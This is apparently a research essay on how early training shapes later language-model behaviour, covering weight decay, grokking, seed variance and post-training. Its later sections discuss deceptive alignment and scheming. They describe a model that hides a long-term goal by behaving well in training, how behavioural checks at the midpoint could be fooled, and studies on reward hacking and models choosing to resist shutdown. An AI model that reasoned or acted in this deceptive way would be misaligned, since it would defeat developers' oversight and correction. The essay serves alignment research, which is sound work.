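The addition networks saw all their training examples at each of 40,000 steps, but pretraining is closer to a single pass through the data. The Olmo 3 team trained the 7B model for one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped the 32B run at 5.5 trillion, before it had completed a pass. They had already removed most repeated web pages, along with near-copies and boilerplate passages, in three rounds of deduplication that cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

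"Seen once" is only an approximation. The team discarded the lowest-quality 40% of each topic and repeated the better text up to seven times. A fact can also recur in thousands of documents that share no wording, so a model that sees most sentences about once may see the date of a famous battle many thousands of times.

Memorising a sentence lowers the loss only if the sentence appears again, whereas memorising sums lowered the addition network's loss at the very next step. Early solutions in pretraining are therefore more likely to be crude general rules, such as predicting common words, than memorised answers. A better rule can replace a crude one, but it may not have the large advantage in efficiency that caused a general rule to replace the memorised sums.

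In the addition networks, Wang and Aitchison's moving average reaches back over 1,000 passes through the data. At OLMo-1B's peak learning rate, it covers about 105 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of the run.

They also found that the best weight decay fell as the training set grew, so that the average kept covering about the same number of passes. They tested two kinds of image classifier and a 124-million-weight language model, the last with one seed per setting. If the rule holds for pretraining, a developer who tunes weight decay for a larger dataset will keep the cumulative decay of a one-pass run about constant, so the run would take more steps without erasing more of its early history.

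In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best weight decay rose with the number of times the data was repeated. It reached 1.6, sixteen times the usual value, for a model with 30 million weights. If developers run short of new text and start repeating old text, their runs will look more like grokking experiments, with both repeated data and stronger weight decay.

Current economics favor spending only part of a larger computing budget on longer training. Meta's researchers trained many small models to find the best split of a fixed budget between model size and data. They fitted the best number of training tokens as $N^*(C) = AC^{0.53}$, where $C$ is now the computing budget and $A$ a constant. Ten times the budget calls for about 3.4 times the tokens, and most of the rest goes into a larger model. For their budget, the formula suggested about 402 billion weights and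 16.55 trillion tokens. The calculation gives no reason to repeat old data while new data are available. Larger models also tend to use larger batches, so the number of steps may not rise. The Olmo 3 32B run had twice the batch size of the 7B run and fewer than half the steps.

### No zero-loss set, and a cold finish

The next word of a text is uncertain even for a perfect model, so the pretraining loss stays well above zero and the gradients for predicting words continue throughout training. Weight decay acts alongside them from the start, whereas in the arithmetic experiments it took over after the model had fit the data. In a sense this leaves early solutions more open to change, because the main loss keeps acting on them. But if two solutions predict text equally well, weaker forces such as weight decay still decide between them, and they have only the limited time shown in the table.

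The fall in the learning rate shortens that time again. Llama 3 405B's rate fell to about 1% of its peak. At that final rate, the moving average would span 12.5 million steps, ten times the length of the run, so most of what the model held as the rate fell remains at the end.

Some developers then raise the learning rate again. Olmo 3 7B ended pretraining at 0.00003 and began the next stage, midtraining, at about 0.0002. Midtraining covers 100 billion tokens of selected text and examples of tasks. The team tracks the noise in its updates as the squared learning rate divided by the batch size, the quantity that Das and colleagues summed over a run. Because midtraining also halved the batch size, this measure returned to 96% of its pretraining peak. Midtraining and a later stage on long documents together add only about 0.6 to the cumulative decay, which leaves more than half of an unmaintained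 weight. If these stages do replace anything old, weight decay alone is unlikely to be the reason.

### Settled grammar and unfinished chemistry

A language model learns thousands of things at once, at different speeds. In the *PolyPythias* runs, which lasted 143,000 steps, models learned to make words agree in gender between steps 100 and 1,000. Their information about parts of speech, sentence structure and names improved rapidly until about step 10,000, then stayed steady for most tasks, except in the smaller models. From then on, the parts of the models that carry this information changed more and more slowly. The learning rate may explain part of this slowing, since the measured rate of change peaked when the warm-up ended and then fell along with the learning rate.

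Rare skills come later because the model sees examples of them less often and can partly lose what it learned in between. With Olmo 3 7B's batch size, a pattern that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about every 24 steps, or about 59,000 times in the run. A pattern a thousand times rarer appears about every 24,000 steps, or 59 times in all. At the peak learning rate, weights used only for the rarer pattern would lose about half their size between appearances. Unless related text keeps those weights in use, the model has to relearn the pattern repeatedly.

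The addition networks were trained on each example about 9,400 times before cleanup began. By that standard, the common pattern has been repeated more than enough for a late solution to replace an early one, while the rare pattern has had very few of the repetitions it would need. The standard is crude because a large model can learn much from a single example and reuse what it learned elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the same model may have lost the effects of its early training on grammar but not on organic chemistry. For rare skills, the relevant early history may fall in the second half of the run, when, according to the table, the least time remains to erase it.

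### Grokking inside pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delays of this kind in a real model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining. For each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist subject), they drew 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 test questions.

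They counted a passage as memorised from the step at which its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They acknowledge that "memorised" is a loose term here, because in a run that shows the model each passage only once, the model may predict a passage well before it has seen it. To measure generalisation, they gave each checkpoint light instruction training and then asked it the test questions.

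The model memorised different groups of passages at different times, and test scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised enough of them. Mathematics and code needed many more memorised passages than common sense did. Li, Fan and Zhou then paired groups of passages with groups of similar questions. In every pair they display, the test score jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this local grokking, because there was no single jump for the whole model.

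The jumps are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers grouped the test questions by the step after which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group's score had to rise sharply at about that step. They also focused on questions that the model came to answer correctly before the end of training. The delay between a group of passages and its matching questions is more informative, but with ten checkpoints it can be measured only coarsely.

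Their evidence about the model's internal processing bears more directly on early history. They recorded which experts the model used in each layer for each passage, and compared these routes by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. Early in training, nearly all passages took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorised individual passages, then converged again after memorisation, although the loss on those passages had stopped changing. The convergence was strongest in the early layers, but in the last layer the routes grew more varied. So the model kept changing how it processed text it already predicted well, as the addition networks did during their plateau.

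A change of route doesn't establish that an old circuit disappeared, because the model could have replaced one computation with another or moved the same computation to a different expert. Li, Fan and Zhou report correlations above 0.92 in absolute value between their route measures and test scores, but these rest on ten checkpoints at most, and two quantities that both drift steadily over training will correlate whether or not one explains the other. They also didn't follow two runs with different early training, so the study can show that late reorganisation happens in pretraining, but not that it makes runs converge.

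### Fifty runs with similar scores and different answers

*PolyPythias* compares runs with different seeds, which set both the initial weights and how documents are packed into batches. Final accuracy at each size was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size. The paper also compares individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

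Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers. It fell to about 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 63% of the time. Meanwhile, each model's agreement with its own final answers kept rising, so each model was settling on its own set of answers.

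More than 130,000 further steps therefore did not bring the answers closer together. This is the clearest sign in the language-model evidence that differences between seeds can last, but it has limits. The models have at most 410 million weights, and when a small model is mostly guessing, two seeds will disagree for uninteresting reasons. Noise from later batches also separates runs, so early training can't explain all of the disagreement. Separating the two effects would require a test with many copies of one half-trained model. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models did converge again, which is a reason to doubt that the 0.5 would hold at frontier sizes.

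The two odd runs at the largest size had spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other eight runs long before their scores did. Even so, the team needed at least the first 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final performance reliably, so a check at the midpoint would not have reliably predicted it.

Studying seeds is expensive, and there is less evidence for larger models. *PolyPythias* cites work by Madaan and colleagues (2024), who trained ten Llama-type models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

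*Olmo 3* provides a small clue at a larger scale. The team midtrained the 32B model twice from the same pretrained model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of weights to make the final one. Averaging usually ruins two networks that sit in different valleys of the loss, so the two runs probably stayed in the same one. If so, the model's valley was already determined by the end of pretraining, and the order of the next 100 billion tokens did not change it. This fits what Kwok and colleagues found in image classifiers, where changes late in training rarely moved a network to another valley.

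### Post-training

The stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant are short and often use no weight decay. *OLMo* (2024) gives settings for the first generation of OLMo models. Instruction training made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.000002, 200 times smaller than OLMo-1B's peak in pretraining. A second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), taught the model to favour the better of two answers and used a quarter of the instruction-training rate. Both stages had a weight-decay coefficient of zero, so they added nothing to the cumulative decay. The fine-tuning runs in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* used a coefficient of 0.0000001, but even at their highest learning rate they would need 100 billion steps to reach a cumulative decay of 1.

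In DPO, the objective itself preserves the past. The method starts from the aim of earning high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the model as it was when the stage began. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to an answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, then the ideal trained model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta},$$

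where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. OLMo's value was 0.1, so an answer with one more unit of reward has its odds multiplied by about 22,000. Two answers with equal reward keep exactly the odds they had before. No amount of extra training changes this, because the solution that training approaches has the earlier model built into it.

The reinforcement learning (RL) stage now lasts longer. The first RL runs for the 32B reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about five days. After the release, the team continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 32,000 processor-days at the speed the team reports, so the 21-day extension used about a seventh as much processor time. Much of the extension's processor time went into producing answers rather than updating weights.

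The larger difference is in where the data come from. In pretraining, the text is the same whatever the model has learned. In RL, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(y)\,],$$

and the model's own weights $\theta$ determine which answers $y$ it learns from. A habit that the model rarely shows produces almost no data about itself.

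Suppose a model can approach a problem in two ways, A and B, and that B earns more by an amount $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the probability that it tries B. If the model does nothing but choose between them, and a single score for each sets the odds, following the gradient of $J$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

When $p$ is small, the wait before B becomes common is roughly $1/(2\Delta p)$. A model that initially tries B 1% of the time will adopt it about a hundred times sooner than a model that initially tries it 0.01% of the time. Early differences in what models tend to try can therefore lead to large differences in how much RL they need.

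Sampling can make this worse. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing B on each attempt, and the training stage has a million attempts, there is a 37% chance that it never produces B. If other answers do worse than A, training also keeps making A more likely and B even rarer. If A and B get the same reward, training favors neither on average, but random differences between batches still change their probabilities, and once one has nearly taken over, the other appears too rarely to recover. Two copies of the same model could then end up with opposite habits, and longer training would make each habit more fixed.

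Developers can counteract this by rewarding variety, adding answers from other models, or training on a fixed set of problems too varied for one habit to work on all of them. If B is common at the start and clearly better, the equation gives the same outcome for every run. Lasting differences are most likely for habits that the reward doesn't distinguish between, or that the model rarely shows.

In the comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk pointed to reinforcement learning (RL) as an example of a path-dependent process, since different seeds often give quite different results in almost any RL paper. Most of those results come from systems that are much smaller than language models and learn from scratch, whereas a pretrained model begins with broad knowledge and a strong tendency to write sensible text. A direct test would start several RL runs from one pretrained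 model, vary only the seed, and check at intervals whether the runs' answers become more or less similar.

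## Would longer training change the goals a model has acquired?

A habit can survive any amount of reinforcement learning if the reward doesn't distinguish it from its alternatives. Hubinger makes a similar argument about goals. He describes a deceptively aligned model whose behaviour in training no longer depends on its ultimate goal, so training doesn't correct that goal. If he is right, a bad goal acquired early could survive a training run of any length.

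### How an early goal could become permanent

A proxy goal matches the intended goal during training but differs from it. Hubinger's example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is an agent trained to reach a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Developers can correct this by moving the coin. Hubinger assumes that they will eventually correct every such shortcut, so that only a model that fully understands what they want can score well.

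A model can understand the intended goal without having it. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because it has some other long-term goal and expects that behaving well now will let it pursue that goal later.

Hubinger describes how training might produce such a model. Its proxies and its knowledge of the world improve together, but he expects the knowledge to improve faster. Eventually the model knows more about what its trainers want than its proxies let it act on, and closing this gap would lower the loss. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to whatever the trainers want, but the pointer is hard to get exactly right. He compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Training could instead make the model pursue its existing proxies over the long term. A model that wants gold coins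 forever, and knows that it is in training, can work out that it should please its trainers now and collect coins later. Hubinger thinks this change is smaller and immediately lets the model use everything it knows about what its trainers want.

After that, a model that wanted stamps or paperclips would behave the same during training as one that wanted coins. Hubinger says the proxies have "crystallized" because no gradient favours one over another, "except for regularization updates". He doesn't say what those updates would do.

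By the same reasoning, a good goal would be stable if the model's proxies came to match the intended goal perfectly before the model learned about its training, because the model would then gain nothing from deception. Hubinger considered this order very unlikely when the intended goal is complex. He also guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive, because predicting text is a simple objective. Training on human feedback worried him more.

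In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith breaks the idea into three prerequisites. The model must know that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the episode (the stretch of behaviour that training rewards), and conclude that earning reward now will serve those goals, in particular by giving it or other AIs more power later. Carlsmith says a goal could come to extend beyond the episode before the model understands its training, or training could extend it because that improves the model's performance, as in Hubinger's account. In the first case, there is a period when the model has the goal but does not yet hide it, so training could still correct it.

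### What weight decay would do to such a goal

Let $g$ stand for the weights that hold the goal and $w$ for all the others. Hubinger's claim is that the loss is the same for any two long-term goals $g$ and $g'$,

$$L(g, w) = L(g', w).$$

The goals therefore form part of a zero-loss set, and weight decay can in principle move a model from one to another. But it can't simply remove the long-term goal, because a deceptively aligned model without one would have no reason to behave well. Its loss would rise, and the gradient would strengthen whatever goal remained.

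What it does instead depends on how the network stores the goal. Suppose a model can care about coins with strength $g_1$ and stamps with strength $g_2$, and that it behaves well as long as $g_1 + g_2 = 1$. Early training leaves it at (1, 0), caring only about coins. Weight decay shrinks $g_1$, and the loss then pushes both strengths up equally, because either goal would do. The model slides towards (½, ½), and

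$$g_1 - g_2 = e^{-C},$$

where $C$ is the cumulative decay since the goal formed. If each strength is instead a product of three weights, the model behaves like the three-factor model with several endpoints. The penalty is now $g_1^{2/3} + g_2^{2/3}$, which equals 1 at (1, 0) and 1.26 at (½, ½). The model stays at (1, 0), and the early goal survives any amount of weight decay. A goal in a language model would probably act through many layers, so the second case may be closer, but neither is a realistic picture of how a network might hold a goal.

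Even in the first case, a real training run might be too short to erase the difference between the model's concern for coins and for stamps. If the goal formed halfway through Llama 3 405B's pretraining, about 40% of that difference would remain at the end, with 0.7 of the model's concern on coins and 0.3 on stamps. If the goal formed in post-training, where Hubinger saw more danger, it might not change at all, because that stage often uses no weight decay.

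Weight decay also erodes some weights much faster than others. A commenter under a post by Xu, Westover and colleagues suggested that training on real text constantly counteracts the decay, and that weights "sag" when the text stops supporting them. The commenter wondered what a model would lose first if it trained only on history facts written in capitals, and whether it would forget its science before it learned to write everything in capitals. If this account is right, a deceptive model's goal is fairly well protected, because the model relies on it whenever it decides to behave well. The concept of a gold coin is protected too, because the model needs it to predict text. A safety behaviour that current training never exercises does not get this protection.

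Noise could change the goal even without weight decay. If two goals lead to the same output on every example, each batch has the same loss under both, so batch noise can't move the model between them. If they lead to slightly different outputs, noise can change the goal at random, but the loss can also favour one of them.

Carlsmith asks whether a schemer's goals would "float around" in this way, because his third prerequisite depends on the answer. A model has less reason to play along with training if doing so won't protect its goal. So if long training reliably changed goals, it would weaken one motive for deception as well as the consequences of deception. But a model might still play along if it accepted some drift, or expected other AIs with similar goals to benefit.

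### A better goal or only a cheaper one?

If weight decay moves a model between goals with equal loss, it favours the one that produces the same behaviour with smaller weights, whether or not the developers intended it. Hubinger's simplicity argument suggests that this would not be the intended goal.

Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and the goal itself. He assumes the first two are nearly the same in every model that scores well, so only the goal can differ in complexity. A model that shares the trainers' goal has to specify it in full, while a deceptive one needs only a simple long-term goal and can infer what the trainers want from its knowledge of the world. The more complex the intended goal, the larger the deceptive model's advantage. Hubinger also makes the point by counting. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended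 goal, several ways to point at it, and a huge number of ways to want something else.

An audience member objected that the deceptive model should be more complex, since it needs its own goal and a model of its training. Hubinger replied that the extra work is computation the model does afresh each time it runs, which takes up no extra space in the weights. He conceded that this makes deceptive models slower. A training method that strongly favoured fast computation might avoid them, but he expects its models to generalise badly.

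In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the counting. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and generalise, so by the same reasoning neural networks should always overfit, and they don't. Hubinger's defence is that one should count in terms of the information needed to specify each model in its weights. Memorising takes more information than learning a rule, so this way of counting doesn't favour overfitting. This deals with the overfitting example, but the dispute then becomes which goals need the least information to specify in real weights, and nobody has measured that.

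Carlsmith finds a loose version of the counting argument more plausible than a strict one, and he doubts that the simplicity advantage is large. A capable model already represents what its trainers want, so a goal that points to that representation may be only slightly more complex than one that points to coins. Hubinger would answer that the pointer must be right in every training situation, and that many slightly wrong pointers exist.

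The simplicity argument also has to be restated in terms of weight size before it applies to weight decay. In the arithmetic networks, the amount of data determined whether weight decay favoured the rule or the memorised table. Which of two goals needs smaller weights may similarly depend on the training data and on how the network represents each goal. If the intended goal needed smaller weights, longer training could improve the model, but training would still need a path to that goal from the one the model has. Hubinger expects further training on a deceptive model's mistakes to make it more cautious about revealing itself, because that is a smaller change than replacing its goal.

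### A good property can also disappear

Longer training could also remove a goal that developers want to keep. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* includes a diagram in which a late component E replaces C or D. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine that C carries a safety property, which E destroys "at the last minute".

One suggestion is that a network might develop general-purpose reasoning circuitry late in training that handles more cases per weight than the specialised circuits it replaces. Those specialised circuits might include the ones that made the model honest or limited its aims. Hubinger's pointer to the trainers' wishes would similarly replace the proxies within the goal itself. This would improve the model if the proxies were bad, but if developers had carefully trained good ones, it would undo their work.

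In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's examples, a test can show that a question-answering system reports what it believes, but only while the system is below some level of ability. Developers could confirm its honesty halfway through training, but would then have to hope that the relevant circuits survived the rest of training. They could also train the system to be honest at that point, but such corrections might be "shallow patches" that later training erases.

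Some safety properties get worse in later stages of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that Olmo 3's values, measured by its answers to subjective questions, change during post-training, and that the model becomes less safe after DPO. But post-training uses new data and a new objective, so this result doesn't show that longer training on the same objective would have the same effect.

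### What a check halfway through is worth

| Course of training | What a check at the midpoint finds | Later training | Use of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early goal persists and is visible | the goal the finished model will have | changes little | predicts the outcome, and a correction may last |
| A late component replaces the early one | a property that looks stable | destroys it | gives false reassurance, or a false alarm |
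| The model is already deceptive | good behaviour | preserves the hidden goal | misleads unless it looks inside the model |

Hubinger would inspect the model at the midpoint rather than test its behaviour. If path dependence is high, developers can examine a model's proxies while it still knows too little about its training to hide them, and correct them before deception begins. He advises against searching for deception afterwards and training until it no longer shows. He thinks developers should try staging opportunities to misbehave, because early deceptive models might fall for them and the examples would be valuable to study, but he expects this to stop working on more capable models.

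Low path dependence makes inspecting a model midway through training less reliable, but it doesn't in itself make the outcome better or worse. The outcome depends on which solution training eventually favours, and Hubinger's best guess for the low path dependence case was also a deceptive model. An inspection method that works only on smaller or less capable models would then be most useful for studying how goals form, because its results might not apply to the finished model.

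### Training on values before post-training

No experiment described here tests goals in the sense of Hubinger's argument, which would require a model that has a long-term goal, knows it is in training, and behaves well to protect that goal. The experiments measure what language models answer, choose or refuse. This behavior can change without any change in goals, and models with different goals can behave the same way. The experiments do show whether some dispositions from one stage of training survive the next.

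In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers asked the models to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown. The model without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with them 9%. After identical post-training, with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%.

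The effects of early training sometimes reversed after post-training. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. The timing of documents about well-behaved AI mattered little. Adding them throughout gave a final misalignment rate of 13.2%, and adding about a tenth as many after midtraining gave 15.2%. Tice and colleagues ran one seed per condition and used no reinforcement learning.

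Timing mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, to about 10% of the documents for a 3-billion-weight model. One version was trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the last stage. After identical post-training, the early version made risky choices about 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that neither version had trained on. For smaller models with a fifth as much pretraining, the gap was about 4 points. The early and late versions were about equally good at resisting attempts to make them answer harmful requests, with the late version slightly better.

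Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. All of them got worse at following the principles, but the models that had seen the reflections from the start kept their lead. Refusals were less durable, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, regardless of how the model was pretrained. Including 3,000 of the original safety examples in the chemistry data largely prevented both kinds of loss.

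Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The model that had seen the reflections from the start still cited the missing principles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. Some effect of pretraining had therefore survived without support in post-training. But the benefit in the moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same style as the reflections. They leave open whether that benefit would survive reinforcement learning.

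The "early" models in both studies saw the added material throughout pretraining, so the studies test whether a lasting change to pretraining survives post-training, not whether a brief early change survives the rest of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, come closer to separating the stages. They introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, or after 60%. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the models that started on this material at 0% or 20% were the safest under ordinary sampling. Before that fine-tuning, starting at 20% or 60% had been better. A later start also meant less safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

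*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) draws on recent work in which models given safety training during pretraining kept their safety better under later fine-tuning than models that got it only in post-training. Sam and colleagues found similar results, as did Minder and colleagues for values but not for refusals. A plausible reason is that pretraining connects the behaviour to many more contexts, so a short fine-tuning run disturbs less of it.

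### When later data contradicts the early lesson

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set up a situation close to the one in Hubinger's argument, with two motives that produce identical behaviour in training. In their invented world, an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The shared training couldn't distinguish the motives, and it left each group's original motive in place.

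Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that contradicted the inherited motive. The charter model went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, and the other model went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%. These tests used a model with 110 billion weights, and 190 million tokens of earlier documents did not protect either motive against this 2% change in the data. Similar reversals occurred in other models and with up to a billion tokens of documents.

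The comparison with deceptive alignment is limited because the models in the experiment had no apparent strategy for protecting their goals, and their choices followed the new data. A deceptively aligned model would also give the rewarded answers in the 164 contradictory cases, while keeping its own goal. But the charter model still praised the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. Most conditions had one seed, and the fine-tuning lasted only a few passes, so the experiment can't show whether an inherited motive would fade over a much longer run of ambiguous data.

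Reinforcement learning also weakened the inherited motive. After supervised training on ambiguous examples, a model that had read the charter documents followed the charter 34% more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%. When it reasoned in writing, the charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

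According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when models are trained to reason, while researchers at Anthropic found that some improvements persist through reinforcement learning. The two groups used different documents and training methods, so both findings may be correct for the set-ups tested.

A model's stated attitude can also persist through later training without having the intended effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. They hoped this would keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. After reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks, the models did approve of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned. Presenting reward hacking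 as acceptable in the prompts during reinforcement learning prevented this misalignment.

### Persistence within post-training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much of a safety gain survives a second stage. If $S$ is safety training and $H$ helpfulness training, the surviving share is

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)} .$$

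The measure is 100% if the second stage removes nothing and 0% if the model ends up no safer than one that had only helpfulness training. The average was 84%. The measure compares complete recipes, so it can't show whether a longer second stage would remove more.

Such figures need a control for what later training does to any model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models trained to stop following certain cues in their prompts. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the Gemma models had lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement. But the fine-tuning also made the original model follow cues more often. With that increase subtracted, none of the Gemma results differed from zero by more than the variation between seeds. The apparent return to an earlier disposition was probably a general effect of the fine-tuning.

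Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested whether a model recovers when developers reduce $\beta$ in DPO, a form of preference training. Pollanen treats $\beta$ as the strength of the preference training because it multiplies the preference term in the loss, although it has the opposite effect in DPO's exact solution. One training schedule used $\beta = 0.01$ for 200 steps. The other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen compared the two over five seeds, using a few fixed questions for each ability. A positive score means that the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

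| Ability | 0.01 for 200 steps | 0.02, then 0.01, 200 steps each | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Answer format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Scores were lower after exposure to the higher setting, an effect Pollanen calls hysteresis. Only the last row measures something close to a value or disposition, and its difference is based on two questions and isn't statistically significant. Even the difference for logic, which was significant in a t-test, had a p-value of 0.0625 in a second test that makes fewer assumptions. That is the lowest p-value the second test can give with five pairs.

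The path through the higher setting was also twice as long, so the extra training, rather than the setting, could have caused part or all of the loss. A third path, with 400 steps at 0.01 throughout, would separate the two effects. Weight decay was too weak to reverse anything, since even a coefficient of 0.1 gives a cumulative decay of only 0.002 over 400 steps at Pollanen's learning rate. The second phase was no longer than the first, so the scores might still have recovered with more steps at the lower setting.
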